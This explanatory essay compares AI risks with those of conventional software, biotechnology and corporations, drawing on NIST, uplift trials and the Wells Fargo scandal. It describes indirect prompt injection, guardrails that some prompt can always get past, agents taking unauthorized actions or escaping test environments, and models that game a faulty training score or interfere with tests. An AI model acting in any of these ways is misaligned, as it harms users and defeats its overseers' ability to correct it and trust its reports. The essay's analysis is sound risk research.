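Security shows the contrast with ordinary software most clearly. Suppose the search box on an online shop lacks a check, so anything a visitor types can run as a command in the shop's database. A stranger could use it to read customers' addresses. An engineer can find the faulty line and change it so that the program treats what visitors type only as search text. The software's maker can then send the correction, or patch, to every shop that uses the program. Stanford HAI describes the standard process, in which specialists catalogue each weakness and rate its severity so that vendors and users can install patches.

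Suppose the shop also has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their orders. A stranger sends an email telling the assistant to reveal someone else's address. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and its profile reports that researchers have already used it to steal data and run malicious code.

Both attacks make a system treat data as a command. Engineers can keep the two separate in the database, but the assistant receives both the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and it learned to follow instructions in text. The developer can train it to ignore this particular email, but the attacker can reword the request. The developer also cannot remove the ability to follow instructions, because that would make the assistant useless.

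Other kinds of model have similar weaknesses. Someone who understands how a face-recognition model works can fool it with a slightly distorted picture. According to Stanford HAI, one group of researchers argued that such vulnerabilities are often "features" rather than "bugs", meaning that they come from what the model learned to do its task.

The defences also have a mathematical limit. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, proved that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a model from producing forbidden content. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. It builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others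 that can't be proved.

Conventional software has this limit too. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every possible computer virus, and people still use virus scanners. The more important difference between AI and other software is the input. NIST quotes Vassilev's explanation that AI systems take instructions in human language, which offers almost endless ways to hide a harmful request. A conventional program can often reject everything except a much narrower input, such as a date or a number.

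Some old software has weaknesses that no patch can fully remove. The original design of email didn't check who had sent a message, and decades later companies are still adding protections against forged senders. Engineers wrote that design, so they knew what it failed to check, whereas they often discover a learned model's weaknesses only when someone exploits them.

Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack gets through. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Security teams already do all three for conventional software. For a shop with an AI assistant, limiting the damage matters most, and the safest measure may be the ordinary one of letting the assistant open only the current customer's order, so that it can't reveal anyone else's address.

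### AI in a list of digital risks

A taxonomy that covers all digital technology is another way to check how much AI risk is inherited from earlier technology. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Taxonomy of Digital Technology Risks* (2025) has three themes: AI and automation, connectivity and security, and changes in the industries behind the technology, especially computer chips. It treats these as part of what some economists call the fourth industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and early computing, and uses the earlier three to anticipate the risks of this one.

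Several categories from AI taxonomies reappear. The connectivity theme includes cyberattacks on essential services, attacks by governments and data breaches. The industry theme includes competition between states over chips and supply chains, which overlaps with MIT's category on races between developers or states. Job losses and shifts in economic power between countries also appear, but under AI and automation.

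The overlap is better evidence for some of these categories than for others. Cyberattacks and supply-chain disputes appear under themes that would make sense without AI, so their presence supports calling them generic or amplified. Job losses appear because the taxonomy counts AI as a digital technology, so their presence doesn't show that the risk is older than AI. The comparison with steam power is better evidence of that, since machines have been replacing workers for over two centuries. The Centre does see one difference, which is that better machines and better-educated workers raised output separately in earlier revolutions, while AI may improve the productivity of both machines and workers.

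The discussion of AI and automation deals mainly with work, productivity and trade, because the taxonomy is meant to help businesses and governments plan for economic change. The discussion therefore can't settle whether a model with the wrong goal is a new kind of danger.

### NIST's position in 2026

NIST's recent security work follows much of what Grotto and colleagues recommended. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, a 2025 NIST post, Victoria Yan Pillitteri writes that many of the controls AI systems need are the same as those for any other software and need not be repeated. NIST therefore planned "overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of security and privacy controls to AI. They would include only controls that need special treatment for AI or that address AI-specific risks. A shop, for example, would still follow the standard rules on passwords and use an overlay for its AI assistant.

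NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses, including single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. NIST is still drafting them. NIST changed the title in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new title covers the same systems.

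NIST is taking the same approach with its Cybersecurity Framework. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a December 2025 draft that adds three AI topics to the framework's existing list of outcomes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. *Cyber AI Profile*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), records three working sessions on the draft in spring 2026.

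NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also under revision. According to a notice on the online edition, the White House told NIST in the 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The table above lists false information and environmental damage as amplified risks, and removing the references would not change how much AI adds to either.

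NIST has nevertheless begun to write separate material where the older frameworks fit badly. A NIST bulletin (2026) announces a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a new index for attacks on agents. This gives security teams a shared vocabulary for techniques such as prompt injection. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) refers to the "unique challenges" of AI incidents, but the plans that followed include updating the existing guide to cybersecurity incidents as well as exploring new resources for model developers.

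The clearest break with the older frameworks concerns agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent might also make an unauthorized payment from a company bank account it has permission to use, which a firewall that keeps strangers out would not prevent.

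## Risks shared with biotechnology

One subdomain of the MIT team's taxonomy covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Cyberattacks are naturally compared with software risks, but weapons are better compared with the risks of biotechnology, which uses living things or parts of them to make medicines, crops and other products. NIST defines the weapons risk of generative AI as "eased access to" dangerous information and design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, this definition would also fit biotechnology, because cheaper equipment and published methods have enabled more and more people to alter organisms since the 1970s without relying on chatbots.

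### Dual use, accidents and releases

Knowledge is "dual-use" if it has both good and bad uses. Someone who understands how a disease spreads can plan a vaccination campaign or an attack. AI tools for science are also dual-use. Bengio and colleagues describe a tool built to make molecules less toxic that needed only trivial changes to make them more toxic. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

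Biotechnology can also do harm by accident. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. The closest AI equivalent is a system that escapes the environment where its developer is testing it. The match is imperfect because an AI agent chooses the steps of its escape, whereas a virus escapes passively, through a faulty vent or on someone's clothes.

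Nobody can recall an organism once it has spread. In 1952 a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear his estate of rabbits. Within about two years the disease had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and crossed into neighbouring countries. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call the release of a model's weights "irreversible" for a similar reason in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The developer can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but people who already have them can keep using them and pass them on.

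This problem applies only to open models, whose weights are widely available. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can block a user or withdraw the model, much as a laboratory can destroy a virus that has never left its freezer.

### Organisms that copy themselves and evolve

Viruses, like AI models, can exist in thousands of copies at once. Armand-Delille infected only two rabbits with the myxoma virus, and the virus made all the later copies itself. Model weights don't copy themselves; a person or a program has to copy the file, find a computer powerful enough to run it, and start it. Some conventional software does copy itself, as the Morris worm did across thousands of computers in 1988.

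Organisms also evolve without human intervention. Scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia in 1950, and within a few years milder strains were common. These strains spread further because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to pass them on. The rabbits also evolved to become more resistant. A released AI model normally keeps the same weights until someone trains it further, for example to remove its safeguards, so the description "copies itself and changes beyond its makers' control" fits the myxoma virus better than it fits most AI models.

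Replication can still be part of an AI-specific risk, but only when combined with a trait that organisms lack. In the earlier example of agents that delete the wrong customer records, that trait is the ability to interpret instructions.

### Marginal risk and its six steps

Because biotechnology fits the description of the weapons risk, that risk looks either generic or amplified. Which of the two it is depends on its marginal risk, or how much AI adds to what people could already do. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous diseases, for example, but so can a library. (Some AI laws make a similar allowance for information that is already public.)

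Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open foundation models, which are large open models that other people can adapt to many uses. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
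4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, either with new defences or by improving old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

They worked through two cases. In the first, an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software. They judged the marginal risk to be low because hackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws, and the team knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. The second case was fake sexual images of real people, an old abuse that open models had made much easier. Good defences were hard to find, partly because the models could run on an ordinary laptop, and the team judged the marginal risk to be considerable.

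Such assessments can go out of date quickly, as the one on software flaws did. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that AI developers increasingly found attackers, some linked to governments, using their models in cyber operations. The fourth step therefore needs repeating whenever models improve substantially.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons had neither an estimate of the existing risk nor evidence of added risk. They point out that the incomplete studies are insufficient to show that open models make society less safe, though not necessarily wrong.

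They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over. In those scenarios the risk without AI is zero, so all of the risk is marginal. Marginal risk can therefore separate generic risks from amplified ones, but separating amplified risks from AI-specific ones still requires comparing their mechanisms.

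### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of a biological attack that kills a million people, and that AI raises the chance to 0.15% without making an attack deadlier. These figures are invented. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths per year without AI and 1,500 with it.

| Situation | Chance of an attack each year | Expected deaths per year |
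|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| With AI | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Difference (marginal risk) | 0.05 percentage points | 500 |
| With AI and a defence that halves the chance | 0.075% | 750 |

A newspaper could accurately report the same increase in risk by saying that AI had raised the risk of an attack by half, or that it had added a one-in-2,000 chance of an attack each year. The expected number of deaths is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing an attack.

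The last row shows why looking only at the marginal risk is a mistake. A defence that works against every attack, whether or not the attacker used AI, could leave people safer than they were before AI existed. Safeguards on AI models alone could at best bring expected deaths back down to 1,000.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 0.1%, and ten companies release models one after another, each adding 0.01 percentage points. Every company can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk compared with the previous model, but together they have doubled the yearly chance to 0.2%. Measuring the whole increase requires comparing the latest model with a world without AI, or at least with an internet search.

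### Early studies and the precautions of 2025

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves what people can do. In 2024, NIST summarised the early studies of biological uplift as finding "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these studies, in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable, but with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

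NIST added that the effect of AI would depend on what was stopping attackers. A chatbot might help them a lot if they lacked information, but it would probably help them less if they lacked materials, equipment or practical skill.

In 2025, three leading developers decided they could no longer assume their models' effect on biological risk was small. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and activated the corresponding safeguards for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than it had used before. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning during testing. The extra protections included filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

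None of the three had proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because they couldn't rule it out. This reverses the burden of proof in Grotto and his colleagues' presumption. The reversal is reasonable when the first proof could be a deadly attack.

Some evidence supported the decisions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift and that this contributed to its decision. But they note that earlier trials were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

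### The trials of 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. These novices answered difficult biology questions or solved problems on a computer. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they outscored experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

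A trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models with some of their safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

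The people with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate stages, and more people completed the stage with AI than without it in 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

The range is so wide because very few participants finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), who also expected higher success rates than the study found. Hong and colleagues cite the survey's forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

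One explanation for the difference between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire at the laboratory bench. Participants in both halves of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

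Lack of tacit knowledge was only one of the obstacles. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) reanalysed the trial using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had credited 56 people with making the right choices at a planning stage done entirely on a computer. Only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan, partly because the models had given bad advice. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the practical work was less of a barrier than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what current models can do.

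Two further trials tested planning without any laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited people with a little scientific training to write attack plans. Some used a search engine, some used a model from the start, and some used a model to revise a plan they had already written. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. The team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, even though experts sometimes rated the model's instructions in the other areas as highly as a specialist teacher's. Judging a model by the quality of its answers can therefore overstate how much it helps.

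Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company ran before releasing Beam. Ten people made plans with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help to novices. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure what either adds to a search engine.

The evidence narrowly favours calling the risk amplified. The laboratory result alone would be compatible with a generic risk, but the large gains on computer-based tasks and the improvement in models since 2025 both suggest that AI now adds something, at least to planning. How much it adds in practice is unclear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* warns that nobody yet knows whether randomized controlled trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

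### When AI supplies skill

This verdict is hardest to defend for AI systems that supply skill as well as information. A textbook can list the steps of a procedure, but AI models are beginning to look at failed attempts and explain what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. They add that some systems can give advice over live video.

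An AI coach helps a novice far more than a textbook does, but the harm still comes about in the same way. A person decides to cause harm, obtains the materials, does the work and carries out the attack. AI helps with some of these steps, as other sources of skill have. Biotechnology companies sell kits that let a student carry out procedures that once required a specialist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, got its skill by recruiting trained scientists. AI amplifies the risk because it could make such help cheaper and available to more people.

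Replacing a human expert with an AI model removes one protection, because an expert can refuse to help or go to the police. Developers try to restore this protection by training models to refuse and by watching for misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. The developer of an open model usually can't block users this way, because it doesn't see what people do with their own copies.

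The case also shows that attackers may not be novices. Almost all the trials tested beginners, and GovAI recommends starting work now on trials of how much AI helps experts.

Part of the remedy is specific to AI, because a developer has to test a model to find out what it has learned, while a company that sells a laboratory kit already knows what the kit does. But many of the most useful defences would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Bengio and colleagues list several, including better monitoring of infectious diseases, cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what customers request. Screening targets the product regardless of the process that led to the order, a distinction between product and process that biotechnology regulators have long argued over.

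The risk would be generic if larger trials with current models kept showing that AI adds almost nothing, or if better defences made its advice useless. If the effect turned out to be much larger, the risk would be more serious but still amplified, as long as people were still choosing to attack and using AI to do it.

Automating the laboratory would not be enough to make biological weapons an AI-specific hazard. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Even if it needed none of this help, the intent to make a weapon would still come from the person who requested it.

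The risk would become AI-specific if the AI system itself made the harmful choice. An agent might pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it or, while working on a harmless project, take a dangerous step that nobody requested. A laboratory kit can't do either, because it doesn't choose the next experiment. Bengio and colleagues say that people would lose control of an AI system only if it were capable enough, tended to use its abilities harmfully, and were deployed where it had the opportunity. A fully automated laboratory would provide the opportunity, but not the harmful tendency.

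## Risks shared with corporations

Unlike a laboratory kit, a corporation can decide what to make, whom to hire and which laws to fight. Corporations are therefore the hardest comparator for anyone who thinks misalignment is a new kind of danger. (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its designers, its users or society.)

Two science fiction writers popularised the comparison in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) responded to Elon Musk's example of an AI system assigned to pick strawberries that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that people already live among machines that operate without ever considering whether what they are doing is a good idea, and that "we just call them corporations". Later that month, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross told a hackers' conference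 that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A corporation is an agent with aims of its own, and some of them may be aims that no member holds.
2. These aims can conflict with society's.
3. Corporations outperform individuals.
4. Law has nevertheless contained corporations, at least in part.

The conclusion is that misaligned AI is an old problem and that governments already have the tools to deal with it.

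Neither Chiang nor Stross went quite this far. Chiang mainly wanted technology companies to examine their own behaviour. Stross thought that the law was already failing to control corporations and would do worse with AI systems, which change too fast for courts to follow. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, comes closer. In his slides, he describes corporations as intelligent agents that already belong to society, and asks how people can best get along with them. His answer includes the moral rules and laws that people developed for living with one another.

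### Aims that no member holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the first premise in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List (2021) applies the theory to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. List argues that some organizations meet these conditions, since economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. He suggests treating such groups as a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware.

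A group can adopt a position that all its members reject. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if and only if demand will last, the city will grant a permit and the loan is affordable. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the company decides to build a factory that every director thinks it should not build.

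| | Will demand last? | Will the city grant a permit? | Is the loan affordable? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors unanimously reject the factory if they vote on it directly, but they build it if they vote on the three questions and act on the answers. List and Pettit proved more general results, which show that a group often can't form consistent views just by taking a majority vote on each issue.

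Some people would still call the company's "decision" a figure of speech. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. The answer makes little difference to the people living next to the factory. A more important difference between companies and AI models is that any of the directors could read the minutes, see that nobody wants the factory and call another vote, while a developer has no such record of a goal that a model acquired in training.

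Most conflicts between companies and society arise because companies need money. Stross distinguishes a company's overt goal, such as making cars, from its implicit goal of generating revenue. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but it can also lobby for laws that bring in money whether or not it does so. Stross adds that road accidents, a side effect of an industry that aims to sell cars, kill about 1.25 million people a year.

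*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved terribly. But it points out that the people in a company don't all pursue the same goals. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison, and even a tobacco company's staff would refuse a plan that would kill them and their families. An AI system with a harmful goal need not contain anyone with a reason to refuse.

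### Companies think with human minds

The third premise is true of some tasks and false of others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts. Arbital contrasts this with the board game Go. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong player, but it would probably still have lost to the world champion, because its other employees would not have helped that player much. Similarly, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Arbital describes corporate strategy as more like Go than like aircraft design, and notes that companies often act less intelligently than their cleverest employee.

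Companies are no faster than people at work whose steps must be done in order. A company can't copy its best engineer, so it has to find and train another one, who will have different opinions and may leave, whereas an AI developer can start another copy of a model whenever it has a spare computer.

Some replies to this view give organizations more credit. A comment on an AISafety.info article argues that a sufficiently clever arrangement of ordinary people could match the depth or even the speed of a superintelligence. That may be possible in principle, but centuries of experiments with company structure haven't produced such an arrangement. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's computers as part of the organization. This is a reasonable way to describe a modern company, but it makes the company useless as a comparison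 for AI. If the computers run AI agents, the agents' abilities count as the company's, so AI is partly being compared with itself.

### What the law can reach

Cars are Stross's best evidence for the fourth premise. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional extras. Governments later forced manufacturers to make cars much safer, and the manufacturers still made money. Regulation worked even though the companies had far more engineers than the regulators.

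Legal penalties and public anger have restrained companies partly because companies consist of people with something to lose. Arbital notes that a chief executive can face either one personally, whatever happens to the company's profits. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might benefit, but the people who arranged it would go to prison.

Punishing individuals doesn't always work. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. List reports that an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap and would fill it by holding the company itself responsible.

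List proposes a similar rule for autonomous AI. Regulators would allow it in high-stakes settings only if it could make and act on moral judgements, or if a legal representative took full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Requiring a legal representative is more practical, and it relies on someone other than the AI system having money to pay a fine and reasons to avoid one.

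Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), psychiatrist Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, agrees that companies and AI systems can both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring much of what people value. But it points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody takes this as proof that engineers will never build one. Several readers replied that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI to illustrate it. That is a fair description of most of Chiang's essay, although he also says that the fear of superintelligent AI doesn't necessarily reflect a real threat.

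People have drawn opposite lessons from the analogy. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations "sociopaths" that have also done a great deal of good, and uses them to argue that life with intelligent machines will be very different from the nightmare in films. Whether the corporate record is reassuring about AI depends on which steps the two have in common. We can check this against a well-documented scandal.

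### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo is one of the largest banks in the United States. From 1998, its retail division, the Community Bank, increasingly relied on "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. The bank's values statement promised to start with what the customer needed, but its managers set employees targets for the number of products they sold and raised them most years.

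According to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, thousands of Wells Fargo employees provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. Between 2002 and 2016 they forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards that customers hadn't requested, and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. Employees called this "gaming". Some also changed customers' contact details so that the bank couldn't reach them for satisfaction surveys.

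The division's top managers knew about the gaming as early as 2002. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote the following year that it was "spiraling out of control". The managers kept the targets and told the bank's directors that the problem was individual misconduct.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, gives the share of new accounts into which customers had put more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as sales targets became harder to meet. The bank began to ease the targets in 2013, and by 2016 the share was above 95%. The bank was also policing sales more closely by then, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the easier targets.

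The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales, but their replacements had the same kind of targets. In September 2016 it announced that it would end product sales targets. The directors took back or cancelled more than $180 million in executive pay, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division, later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors' report largely ignored the board's central role.

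### From sales targets to training

The first part of this mechanism applies to AI almost unchanged. The bank wanted customers to buy products they would use, but it rewarded the number of products sold. A developer makes the same mistake when it trains a model on a score that leaves out part of what the developer wants. Researchers call this reward misspecification.

One way to detect the problem also applies to AI. The share of accounts with money in them was informative because it wasn't the figure employees had to increase, although some were already moving money to disguise false accounts. A developer can likewise test a model on a measure that wasn't used in its training. The model could still interfere with the test, which would be the equivalent of altering the contact details.

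The bank's employees already knew that forgery was wrong, and the targets gave them a motive to do it anyway. Some regional leaders objected to the targets, and employees could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Training, however, can weaken whatever might have made a model refuse. The difference is only partial, because a language model has learned a lot about honesty from human writing before a developer starts rewarding it for completing tasks, though the later training adjusts the same weights.

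This affects the remedy. Removing a sales target immediately takes away most of an employee's reason to forge signatures, but a model keeps the bad behavior it learned from a faulty score until someone retrains it, even if its developer has stopped using that score. Blocking a model's bad outputs while training new models on the same faulty score is the AI equivalent of the bank's dismissals.

Investigators could also learn from witnesses and documents why people had acted as they did, but a model's weights contain no such record. The directors' lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and employees told the bank that they had cheated mainly because managers pressured them. Investigators could also trace people who had known about Volkswagen's emissions software.

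Choosing a bad target is a generic risk that companies, schools and governments have long faced. The risk becomes specific to AI when training turns a bad target into a lasting tendency of the system itself. Companies also develop lasting bad habits, but these depend on people who can describe them and decide to stop.

### Races, power and weak governance

Apart from the analogy with AI, corporations and states are major creators and users of AI systems, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* points out. Three of the MIT team's categories are mainly about this role, although they appear on the same list as misaligned models.

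One risk shared with corporations is competitive dynamics, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as competition "by AI developers or state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. In this description, people and organizations compete, and the AI system is what they release.

The description still holds for aircraft. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model and decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aeroplane. It added software that could push the nose down, and left this software out of the pilots' manual. Two of the updated aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Pressure from a rival's progress led to poor decisions about safety, and customers received a dangerous product. The same steps could happen at an AI company, so the risk is generic, although the dangerous product may have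 AI-specific faults.

Experts can regard a generic risk, such as a competitive race, as one of the most serious. Those in the study gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and higher than almost every other risk. On average, they put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if organizations took no new precautions. These figures are averages of opinions, and the wording of the scale could easily have shifted them.

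Power centralization was also among the five most severe risks. It covers a company, a government or a small group that gains power by owning AI. An AI system that sought power for itself would fall under misalignment, even if the two cases looked similar from outside. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by the 1880s, and Chiang complained in 2017 that it was almost impossible to run an online business without Google's services. AI amplifies this older risk because one owner can use a capable model in many industries at once.

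Governance failure occurs among regulators and legislators, and Stross identifies two forms. In regulatory capture, an industry gains influence over the body that is supposed to control it, often because the people who understand the industry have worked in it. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive too late. Stross says the European Union's requirement for websites to warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it appeared in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. AI develops quickly, which makes this existing problem worse.

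The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. For these three categories, that follows almost by definition, because retraining a model would not stop its developer from racing. The remedies have to change what firms and states do, for example through competition law or agreements between governments.

### When institutions no longer need people

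So far, a corporation has been easier to govern than a misaligned AI system mainly because of the people in it. But companies can replace those people with software. Stross says a company keeps each employee only as long as that person does the job more efficiently than software. List notes that group agents are made up of people, whereas an AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running.

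Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because the institutions can't function without their work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, for instance, and a company needs staff.

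If AI systems took over more and more of the work people do now, governments would collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that run AI, so they would have less reason to educate workers or listen to them. A ruler with an army of machines would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. The companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

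Oil-dependent countries need less from their taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a strong democracy, so needing less from taxpayers doesn't by itself make a government undemocratic. These countries are only a partial test, because Norway had stable democratic institutions before it found oil, and because even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and police its streets.

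One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners vote and own shares, and governments take notice of them. However, pensioners' rights depend on judges, officials and police who expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear who would defend the rights of a whole population that nobody needed, especially if a few people owned most of the shares.

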